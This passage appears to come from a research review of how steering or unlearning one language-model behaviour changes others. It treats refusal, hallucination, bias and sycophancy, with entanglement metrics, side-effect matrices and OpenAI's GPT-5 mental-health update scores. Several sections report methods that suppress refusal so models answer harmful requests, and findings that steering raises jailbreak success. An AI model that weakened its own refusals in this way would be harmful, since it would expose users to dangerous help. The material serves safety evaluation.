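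Suppose an edit raises a model's score on a bias test from 0.60 to 0.80. It has achieved 0.20 of a possible 0.40, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Here are three invented versions of that edit, with their effects on four other tests where a higher score is better:

| Test | Before | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
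| Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| **Entanglement** | | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.06** |

Edit A scores $\sqrt{0.12^2/4} = 0.06$. Edit B made the model less sycophantic and did no damage, but it gets the same score because squaring removes the minus sign. Edit C also scores 0.06, because it made the model slightly worse at everything. A developer would want to treat these edits very differently but couldn't distinguish them by this score.

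The score also depends on which other tests the benchmark includes. Adding 12 tests that edit A does not affect would halve the edit's entanglement to 0.03, even though the model would be just as sycophantic as before.

Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods, which gives 8.3 for all three invented edits. An edit that does very little can still have a high ratio. For example, LAT had the best ratio for reducing bias in Qwen2.5 7B, at 8.37, despite its low effectiveness. A negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse, since entanglement can't be negative.

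Squaring removes the sign of each change, so the researchers split the squared entanglement into a part from harmful changes and a part from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes in non-target behaviours, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total, so they tended to be larger than beneficial ones.

### Which behaviours moved

The next table averages over models and methods. Each cell gives the entanglement in percentage points, then the share of the squared entanglement that is harmful. The table omits political opinions because a shift in either direction is neither harmful nor beneficial, so the last column covers only moral dilemmas.

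| Steered | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 3.2 (72%) | 2.8 (88%) | 12.9 (99%) | 0.9 (93%) | 6.6 (30%) | 9.7 (92%) |
| Hallucination | 0.8 (70%) | – | 2.9 (83%) | 4.2 (62%) | 1.1 (91%) | 3.1 (61%) | 6.9 (90%) |
| Bias | 0.7 (87%) | 2.2 (52%) | – | 3.7 (67%) | 0.8 (85%) | 3.1 (76%) | 3.4 (93%) |

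Suppressing refusal had the largest side effects, mainly on social behaviours and morality. The averages probably understate the side effects of a successful edit, because most of these edits failed. In the researchers' validation runs, DIM and ACE got the models to answer 54% to 80% of harmful requests, but the other three methods never exceeded 7%. DIM also produced no acceptable edit for Gemma, so only five of the 14 refusal edits worked. If the other nine had no side effects, the five would average about 22 points on social behaviours instead of 12.9.

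Individual results were much more extreme. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. The study reports changes as differences from the unsteered score, so these figures should be percentage points. If so, the model with the 76-point drop must have behaved well on at least 76% of that test's prompts before steering. Each social test has about 110 prompts, so roughly 84 answers got worse.

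GPT-4o judged the social behaviours, and its agreement with human judges on these tests averages 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the refusal judge, agreement was 0.92. Siu and colleagues therefore advise treating the social results as trends rather than precise measurements, though judging errors are very unlikely to explain a drop of 76 points.

Some of the change in social behaviours may really be a change in refusal. One of the social tests checks whether a model claims human traits, and a well-behaved model often replies that it is only an AI. Joad and colleagues counted such replies as a type of refusal, so an edit that suppresses refusal might suppress them too.

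Reasoning scores changed by only about one point on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. They analysed questions about long documents separately, and no edit changed a score on those by more than 6.1 points. But Llama originally scored 26.1% on these questions, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so it had almost no ability to lose. Qwen2.5 7B started at 36.1% and also changed little, which is somewhat better evidence that steering preserves this ability.

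### Improvements and reversals

Suppressing refusal with DIM steering made Llama and Qwen less likely to alter an opinion that a user had asked them to rephrase. This improvement helps explain why only 30% of the squared change in epistemic integrity was harmful. The same caution that leads models to refuse may also lead them to soften harsh opinions, but the study did not test this.

Related behaviours didn't always change together. Models that had stopped refusing requests did not necessarily become more willing to agree with toxic statements. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias. In an additional experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its score by as much as 21.2%. Two of the methods reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

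Two methods with the same target can also have opposite side effects. PCA and CAA both steered Llama away from inventing facts, but PCA made it more faithful to supplied texts and CAA made it less faithful. Side effects may depend as much on the steering direction and method as on the behaviour the developer wanted to change.

Steering against hallucination moved some models' political answers to the right, by up to 25%, and others' to the left, by up to 28%. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives smaller maximums of 21% and 19%. These figures are changes in how often a model agrees with left-leaning opinions, so they don't show where any model stood politically.

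The changes are hard to interpret because Llama failed to give a valid answer to 67% of the political questions across the steering experiments, and Gemma to 35%. The researchers therefore compared the models' probabilities for the two permitted answers. This shows which answer a model favoured, but a user would often have seen neither answer.

Results in smaller models only partly predicted results in larger ones. LAT had the best ratio for bias in the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. But DIM's ratio for bias rose from −2.75 in the smallest model to 0.54 in the middle one and 6.88 in the largest, so a developer who tested DIM only on the smallest would have rejected a method that worked well in the largest.

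Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. They compared the same model with and without steering, so their experiments establish that steering changed the other behaviours, but not why a particular method produced a particular pattern of changes. The results therefore can't show whether moral judgement and refusal share a mechanism or the edit disturbed two separate ones.

### Whether the edits left refusal intact

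Steering against bias or hallucination changed refusal by less than one point on average, while suppressing refusal changed most other behaviours by several points. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between the cyber and safety edits they tested. In both studies the edits differed in strength, which could explain the asymmetry. The bias and hallucination edits were generally less effective than the best refusal edits, so one would expect them to have smaller side effects.

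The researchers also kept only unmistakably harmful requests for the refusal test, and they did not add a *jailbreak*, meaning wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. A model can lose some of its resistance to jailbreaks and still refuse such requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested jailbreaks and found that steering towards other behaviours raised their success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. The study attributes this to overlap between the steering directions and the part of activation space involved in refusal.

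*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found a similar gap after steering models to reduce over-refusal. The models largely kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests, but they became less robust, even when the steering method explicitly controlled for refusal of harmful requests. So small entries in the refusal column are weak evidence that an edit left a model's safeguards intact.

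### Steering only when a condition is met

Ordinary steering changes the activations for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the edit. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method that first checks whether the prompt is of the intended kind. Besides the direction $v$ that changes the behaviour, it uses a condition vector $c$ that represents the prompts to act on. In the version that Siu and colleagues tested, a simple form of the rule is

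$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(x, c) > \theta \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose $c$ is (3, 4) and $\theta$ is 0.8. A prompt with activations (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with $c$, so the system steers it. A prompt at (4, −3) has a cosine of 0, so the system leaves it alone. The same check can control ablation instead of addition.

Siu and colleagues compared this with their standard setting and with a looser one that drops the check and accepts every edit. The looser setting often more than doubled entanglement, but it also let LAT and PCA suppress refusal in Llama, which then answered 58% of harmful requests in validation with LAT and 52% with PCA.

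| Target | Conditional steering compared with the other settings |
|---|---|
| Refusal | As effective as the looser setting in all three models, with side effects closer to the standard setting |
| Hallucination | Generally more effective than both, with slightly more side effects |
| Bias | Performed poorly |

The researchers suggest that conditional steering failed for bias because the bias prompts resemble the Alpaca prompts used to set the threshold, so the system steered too often. Their F1 scores, which measure how accurately each condition picked out the intended prompts, don't fit this explanation well for implicit bias. In Llama, the scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.96 to 0.97 for implicit bias but only 0.71 to 0.94 for extrinsic hallucination, where conditional steering did better.

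Alternatively, the conditions may have distinguished bias questions from Alpaca instructions but not from the other tests. The questions about bias, morality, misconceptions and politics are all multiple-choice, so a condition that responded partly to that format would apply the bias edit to all of them. The researchers found that conditional bias steering made the models much worse at noticing contradictions in supplied texts, and they call for thresholds that work across more varied prompts.

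The method's main drawback is the extra work of choosing a condition and threshold, and Lee and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to such choices. They also note that an imperfect refusal direction can produce inconsistent refusals even when the system correctly detects the condition. As with the gate that Turani and colleagues used for unlearning, a low side-effect score may show only that the system did not intervene on the other test prompts.

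### Why the refusal score says little about harm domains

The benchmark measures effects across kinds of behaviour, such as refusal and sycophancy, but not across harm domains, because it combines all harmful requests into one refusal score. The researchers acknowledge that aggregate results may hide changes within subtypes of behaviour. They also removed requests labelled as hate speech or stereotyping to avoid overlap with the bias tests, so the refusal score omits some domains.

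A small change in that score could hide a serious change in a single domain. The test set has 858 harmful requests, so the average change of 0.7 points after bias steering corresponds to about six requests. Suppose 40 of the 858 were about self-harm (an invented number). If a model answered six more requests after steering, all about self-harm, its rate of harmful answers in that domain would rise by 15 points.

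Conditional steering could in principle confine an edit to one domain, for example by using a condition vector computed from prompts about self-harm. But the strong results for refusal came from conditions that separated harmful requests from everyday instructions, which is much easier than separating self-harm from weapons. If the model represents those two subjects similarly, a threshold low enough to catch most prompts about self-harm may also catch many about weapons.

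## Steering 67 behaviours and predicting the side effects

Siu and colleagues steered a few kinds of behaviour and tested the rest afterwards. Developers would rather know the side effects in advance, so Ong and colleagues investigated whether they can be predicted. They steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured how each intervention affected a fixed list of 67 behaviours. The list covers areas such as coding, tutoring, customer support and safety, with behaviours ranging from using analogies to refusing borderline requests.

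### Estimating one entry of the matrix

The researchers computed each direction by difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one bringing out the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They then added the direction at one middle layer, at five evenly spaced strengths from negative to positive, over the widest range in which the model still wrote coherent text. They used 96 test prompts, 16 from each of six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and borderline-harmful questions. The model answered every prompt four times at each strength, and a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 answers for each steered model.

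For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope measures how quickly behaviour $j$ changes as the steering of behaviour $i$ gets stronger, and the matrix entry is the average slope over all prompts:

$$\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p} \beta_{ijp}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\bar{\alpha}$ is its average and $s$ is the score. Suppose the scores for initiative on one prompt average 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is (−3.6 − 1.9 + 0 + 2.3 + 5.0)/10 = 0.18, so initiative rises by 0.72 points over the full range of 4 units. The side effects below are changes over the full range.

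A slope can miss damage that occurs in both directions. If steering a model either way made its answers less faithful to a document, the two effects would cancel out in the slope, and the entry would be near zero. The researchers looked for curved responses and found only mild ones, but they checked only entries that already had a clear slope.

### Random directions and false alarms

As a control, the researchers also steered along random directions. This changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, while typical side effects were about 30 times larger. The control covered only six cells and used a single random seed.

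The size of the matrix creates a different problem. For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers tested 3,432 possible side effects. If none were real, the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 172 of them. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* deals with this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It uses each result's p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none:

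1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with $0.05 \times k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag that result and all those before it.

With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results pass. The fourth fails, although it would have passed an uncorrected test. In Gemma 3 4B, 1,124 entries remained significant after the correction, and on average at most about 56 of them should be false alarms.

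### How common the side effects were

Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen. That is 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly when it declines a request raised its initiative by 1.09 points. The side-effect matrices were fairly reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86 between versions built from separate halves of the prompts.

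These counts exaggerate the number of distinct changes, because one pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In that pattern, every side effect is the product of two numbers:

$$M_{ij} \approx a_i \, b_j$$

The number $a_i$ is roughly how much steering behaviour $i$ makes the model elaborate, and $b_j$ is how strongly behaviour $j$ responds to elaboration. Steering towards fuller answers increases initiative, the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduces brevity. Steering towards terse answers does the opposite.

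The researchers adjusted the scores for length, in case the judge had given longer answers higher scores on many behaviours, and the pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance. But it accounts for less than half of the effect in 43% to 50% of the matrix's significant entries. In answers from the unsteered models, the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the 67 behaviours are not just different names for a few qualities.

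### Pairs that move in opposite directions

Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A toy model with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the thoroughness score is the first activation minus the second, and the uncertainty score is their sum. Steering towards thoroughness adds 1 to the first activation, while steering towards uncertainty adds 1 to the second.

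| Steered behaviour | Change in activations | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Both edits work as intended, but the first has an increase as its side effect and the second has a decrease. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is 0 in either order. Any symmetric score gives the same prediction for both side effects, so it cannot predict both correctly.

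This limit is fairly mild, because a symmetric score can still get one of the two signs right in every such pair. In principle, it could get about 87% to 91% of the signs right among pairs that affect each other. Cosine similarity did much worse than that.

### How little cosine similarity explained

Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from cosine similarity. They left out one behaviour at a time and predicted the entries that involved it. They also tried several variants of the measure. The table shows how much of the variation in side effects each explained.

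| Model | Ordinary cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 19% |

The best variant for the two Gemma models was *whitening*, which corrects for directions all pointing broadly the same way, but it made the predictions worse in Qwen. The researchers could only tell which variant to use by consulting the matrix they were trying to predict, so even 23% is generous. In a smaller experiment that steered each behaviour at its own layer, cosine similarity explained none of the variation. Raj likewise stresses that both the intended effect of steering and the damage to other abilities can vary sharply with the layer and the strength.

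A steering direction's closeness to the refusal direction, which developers worried about safety might check on its own, also failed to predict the effect on refusal. The correlation between closeness and the measured effect was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models, whereas a useful warning sign would need a clearly positive correlation. The upper limits of the confidence intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19.

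### A study that found the opposite

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* applied the same check to nine behaviours in each of six models, and it worked very well. The paper measured how the share of harmful requests the models answered changed with steering strength. On plain requests, similarity to the refusal direction explained 61% to 92% of the differences in this change between behaviours, and directions closer to refusal made the models safer.

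Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The *Pitfalls* study used harmful requests, which a model would normally refuse, so steering could weaken that refusal. Only 16 of the 96 prompts in Ong and colleagues' experiment were borderline-harmful, and many of those were harmless questions that sounded dangerous. If steering lowered the refusal score by 0.6 points on those 16 and had no effect on the other 80, the matrix entry would be −0.1, about the smallest effect the experiment could typically detect.

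The two studies also used different refusal directions. *Pitfalls* computed several candidates from harmful and harmless requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Ong and colleagues seem to have used their direction for "refusal strictness", which they built from contrasting prompts, as they did their other directions.

The strong correlations may also make the check look better than it is. Each comes from only nine behaviours, whose similarities to the refusal direction fell into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line through two groups can fit well without predicting much within either. To test causation, the study subtracted the part of each steering direction that lay along the refusal direction. In five of the six models, this reduced the effect on safety by only about 15% to 25%, so most of the effect came from the rest of the direction. The researchers suggest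 that refusal has more than one dimension, or that later layers recreate the missing part, as Park and colleagues found with category residuals.

A steering direction that points strongly against the refusal direction is a reason for concern, but one nearly at right angles to it could still make a model less safe.

### Whether this contradicts the unlearning result

Mushtaq and colleagues claimed that the more two domains overlap, the further refusal unlearning spreads from one to the other. Their measure of overlap need not be symmetric, so this claim conflicts less with the steering results than it seems to.

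One method that Ong and colleagues tested is similar in this respect. It compares the steering direction for one behaviour with a probe that detects the other. It predicted the ranking of side effects better than ordinary cosine in five of six comparisons, but its rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.22 to 0.34. One-way overlap may therefore contain some useful information.

Overlap might also matter more among domains of refusal than among behaviours as different as humour and refusal, and unlearning changes weights rather than activations. The two findings could therefore both be true, but the steering study has much stronger evidence, with thousands of measured pairs compared to two edits, and it makes the unlearning claim less plausible as a general rule. Unlearning refusal in many domains, one at a time, would test that claim properly.

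### Predicting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues then built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model, with their scores on all 67 behaviours. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on.
2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the score from the activations at the later layer.
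3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. Multiply a steering direction $v_i$ by $W$ to estimate what it will have become at the later layer.
5. Compare the result with each probe:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

In the toy model, the probe for thoroughness is (1, −1) and the probe for uncertainty is (1, 1). If $W$ changes nothing, steering towards thoroughness gives a forecast of (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1 for uncertainty, while steering towards uncertainty gives (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1 for thoroughness. The two forecasts can thus have opposite signs, which is impossible with a symmetric score because it gives the same value in both cases.

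The researchers tested it on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back, and kept only those that the probes could detect reliably. For each method, the next table gives the percentage of signs it got right among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 68 | 78 | 71 |
| Ordinary cosine | 66 | 75 | 67 |

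Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast was clearly more accurate than that but only slightly more accurate than cosine similarity, and in a matched comparison the difference between the forecast and cosine similarity was not statistically significant in any model. Cosine similarity evidently partly predicts which way a behaviour will move, as it did in Raj's experiment.

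The forecast's advantage is clearer when it ranks all the side effects of a new steering direction. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91. A developer who already had a matrix of side effects could do better by copying those of the most similar behaviour, which gave a correlation of 0.47 to 0.52.

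The forecast is least useful for finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its ranking contained only 18% to 23% of them, so someone who tested only that tenth would miss about four in five. Listing the behaviours that steering usually changes most worked better for finding large side effects. When the forecast identified a large effect, the predicted sign was correct at least 90% of the time.

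The forecast still has the advantage of needing less than 2% as many answers as a full matrix, which matters because a matrix can go out of date. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two behaviours in Qwen3.5 9B that were unconnected until fine-tuning linked them. Before then, steering towards one never produced the other at any layer or strength tested. A developer would therefore need to check for side effects again after each round of fine-tuning.

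### Results for the safety behaviours

The safety behaviours on the list include detecting harmful intent, refusing strictly, and discussing a risky subject without giving operational details. A safety edit does not necessarily have unusually wide side effects. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards detecting harmful intent changed 9 other behaviours, while steering it towards initiative changed 36.

The elaboration pattern affected safety differently in the two model families. The table shows the share of the squared side effects that the pattern accounted for.

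| Affected behaviours | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Four core safety behaviours | 41% | 43% | 60% |

In the Gemma models, elaboration accounted for less than half of the effect on safety. In Qwen, refusal strictness followed the elaboration pattern more closely than about four-fifths of the behaviours did. A developer who steered Qwen towards shorter answers would have good reason to check its refusals, even though the edit seems unrelated to safety.

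The forecast was weak for these behaviours. For the four core ones, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen. The averages from other steered behaviours had lower correlations, 0.04 and 0.10, but a ranking of only four items is very noisy. On a broader set of ten safety behaviours, the averages did better than the forecast in both models.

The 67 behaviours describe how a model responds, whatever the subject. The matrix has a column for refusal strictness but none for self-harm, weapons or cyber, so it cannot show whether steering refusals about one of these subjects would affect refusals about the others.

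### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can also change a model's behaviour just by adding an instruction to the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the answers express a chosen concept, drawn from a list of 500. They measured 11 possible side effects, including worse fluency, knowledge, mathematics and bias, more answers to harmful requests, and more refusals of harmless ones. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the results:

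$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11} \frac{\text{loss on measure } k}{\text{range of measure } k}$$

No activation steering method both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had an equal or smaller composite side effect. The results for Gemma 2 9B on 50 of the concepts illustrate this trade-off. All three measures range from 0 to 2, and each steering method is shown at the strength that gave its best overall balance.

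| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR is a trained method that imitates the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength for each token. It had a stronger effect than prompting but also greater drawbacks. Difference of means, the method used in most of the steering experiments described so far, had less than half the effect of prompting and damaged relevance and fluency more.

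The result does not depend much on giving the 11 measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this still held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The composite is an average, so it can hide a serious failure. A method that made a model answer 55 percentage points more harmful requests and changed nothing else would score only 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's 0.12. It is also easy to prompt a model to mention a concept, so prompting might work less well for changing how a model handles requests about weapons or self-harm.

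The side effects also depended on the language of the prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With most methods, the model still expressed the concept about as strongly, but for 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect, including prompting, relevance fell more outside English.

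## A product update for mental-health conversations and its effect on other categories

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published scores from before and after the update for 13 categories of conversation. These scores resemble one row of a cross-effect matrix for a widely used product, but the comparison lacked experimental controls.

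### What the update aimed at

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists three targets: signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the model's answers.

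A model should decline to explain methods of self-harm, but many people in distress ask for nothing dangerous, as in the posts that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. Refusing to talk would leave the user alone with the fear, and agreeing would reinforce the delusion. The updated model replied that no aircraft can steal thoughts, suggested ways to calm down, and gave a crisis line number. The edit therefore had to change how the model supports people as well as what it refuses.

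### What the safety score counts

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score called not_unsafe, which is the share of responses that another language model grades as containing nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A score of 0.80 means that 20% of the responses were graded as breaking a policy.

A refusal, a cautious partial answer and a warm, helpful one can all count as safe, so a high score does not show that the model supported the user. The standard may have been broader for mental health and emotional reliance, because OpenAI's blog post reports what appear to be the same results for those two categories, without the decimals, as compliance with "desired behaviors", which include encouraging contact with other people.

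Clinicians agreed with each other about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 0.9 from an automated grader does not mean that a given psychiatrist would find nine in ten responses desirable.

### Scores before and after

The last column shows the share of unsafe responses that the update eliminated, calculated with the formula that Siu and colleagues used for effectiveness.

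| Category | 15 August | 3 October | Unsafe responses eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |
| Sexual, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | 58% |
| Sexual, minors | 0.906 | 0.959 | 56% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 | 29% |
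| Illicit, violent | 0.782 | 0.834 | 24% |
| Hate, non-violent | 0.800 | 0.853 | 27% |
| Hate, threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 | 5% |
| Harassment, threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | 15% |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 | 26% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −12% |

The asterisks mark tests that OpenAI created for the update, after the August model launched, and then ran on that model. "Mental health" here covers delusions, psychosis and mania, while self-harm has two separate tests.

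Twelve of the 13 scores rose. The nine categories that the update did not target gained 5 percentage points on average, not far below the 7-point average for the two self-harm tests. Exploitative sexual content gained 12.5 points, more than either self-harm test. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, according to OpenAI's blog post.

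If the distress training caused all these changes, they would suggest a shared mechanism with additional parts for mental health and emotional reliance. However, the gains in untargeted categories have at least three other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the eight-point gain for non-violent illicit requests is that the update also included other training. OpenAI describes its work on distress, but it did not test a version of the model with every other change and without that work, so nobody outside the company can attribute the gain to the mental-health training.

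OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes improvement easier to see but also favours a newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each respond unsafely to 20% of prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's mistakes, the old model would score about 0 and the new one about 0.8, though neither is safer overall. The real tests are less extreme, since the August model already scored above 0.7 on most of them. The bias could be larger for the two new tests if OpenAI collected their prompts from the August model's failures.

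The third possible explanation is general caution. A model that had become more reluctant to discuss anything sensitive could have gained a few points in most categories. The addendum reports tests of jailbreaks, images and factual accuracy, but none of harmless requests.

The evidence for the intended effect is stronger because it comes from more than one measure. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses in real use fell by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. The self-harm estimate reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses about mental health, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These improvements are substantial, though smaller than the scores on the new tests would suggest.

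The clearest sign of a side effect is the drop in factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The three-point rise in hallucinations represents roughly 120 questions, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The apparent decline in the extremism score, by contrast, could be a single response, since the two scores are consistent with 112 and 111 safe responses out of 120.

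### The same two models a month later

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports new scores for both versions, which gives an unusual chance to see how stable the figures are. The table also includes GPT-5.1 Instant, the next model in the series.

| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
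| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Sexual | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.862 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Violence | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 0.700 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.918 |
| Hate | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
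| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

The score for extremism, the only category that had appeared to get worse, now rose by 5.6 points, and the gain on self-harm intent disappeared. The August model's score for emotional reliance was 18 points higher than in the first card, though the model was nominally the same.

OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and some of the other categories have slightly different names in the second card, so random variation is probably not the only cause. The jailbreak test certainly changed. The August model scored between 0.926 and 0.967 on four groups of jailbreak prompts in the first card, but 0.683 overall on an adaptation of the same test in the second.

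The large improvement in mental health appeared again in the second measurement, as did the gains on non-violent illicit requests and sexual content. The October model was therefore probably safer than the August one in several untargeted categories, though the cause is unclear. A five-point change in any one category is much less reliable.

### What GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 changed

GPT-5.1 Instant reversed some of the October update's gains. The rate of unsafe responses in the mental health category roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, though OpenAI calls the decline in performance slight. For emotional reliance, the rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. The scores for hate and harassment each improved by 9 points, so progress in one category did not guarantee progress in another. OpenAI had made the model more conversational, which might encourage attachment, but the company did not test this explanation.

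In early measurements from real use, undesired mental-health responses appeared to become slightly less common with GPT-5.1 Instant, while those involving emotional reliance appeared to become more common. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results because such conversations are rare and the trials were small. The results differed somewhat from those of the company's prepared tests, but those tests are much harder than ordinary use. They typically involve very long conversations in which an earlier model has already given bad responses.

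The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, showed the opposite pattern. Its mental-health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684 compared with GPT-5 Thinking, while its scores for harassment and hate fell from 0.815 to 0.747 and from 0.883 to 0.839, respectively.

According to Mashable's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-5.1 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but found that it refused fewer requests for mature content, especially sexualised text. The not_unsafe score would not necessarily show this change, because a model can refuse fewer requests for permitted sexual text without producing more disallowed text. In a later system card, that score for disallowed sexual content is 0.933 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.940 for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

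### When mental health and self-harm diverge

OpenAI later added a more demanding test, described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in which simulated users keep a conversation going and react to what the model writes. This test grades every response, whereas the earlier ones graded only the final response in a fixed conversation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for several generations of models. Sol, Terra and Luna are the three versions of GPT-5.6, with Sol the most capable.

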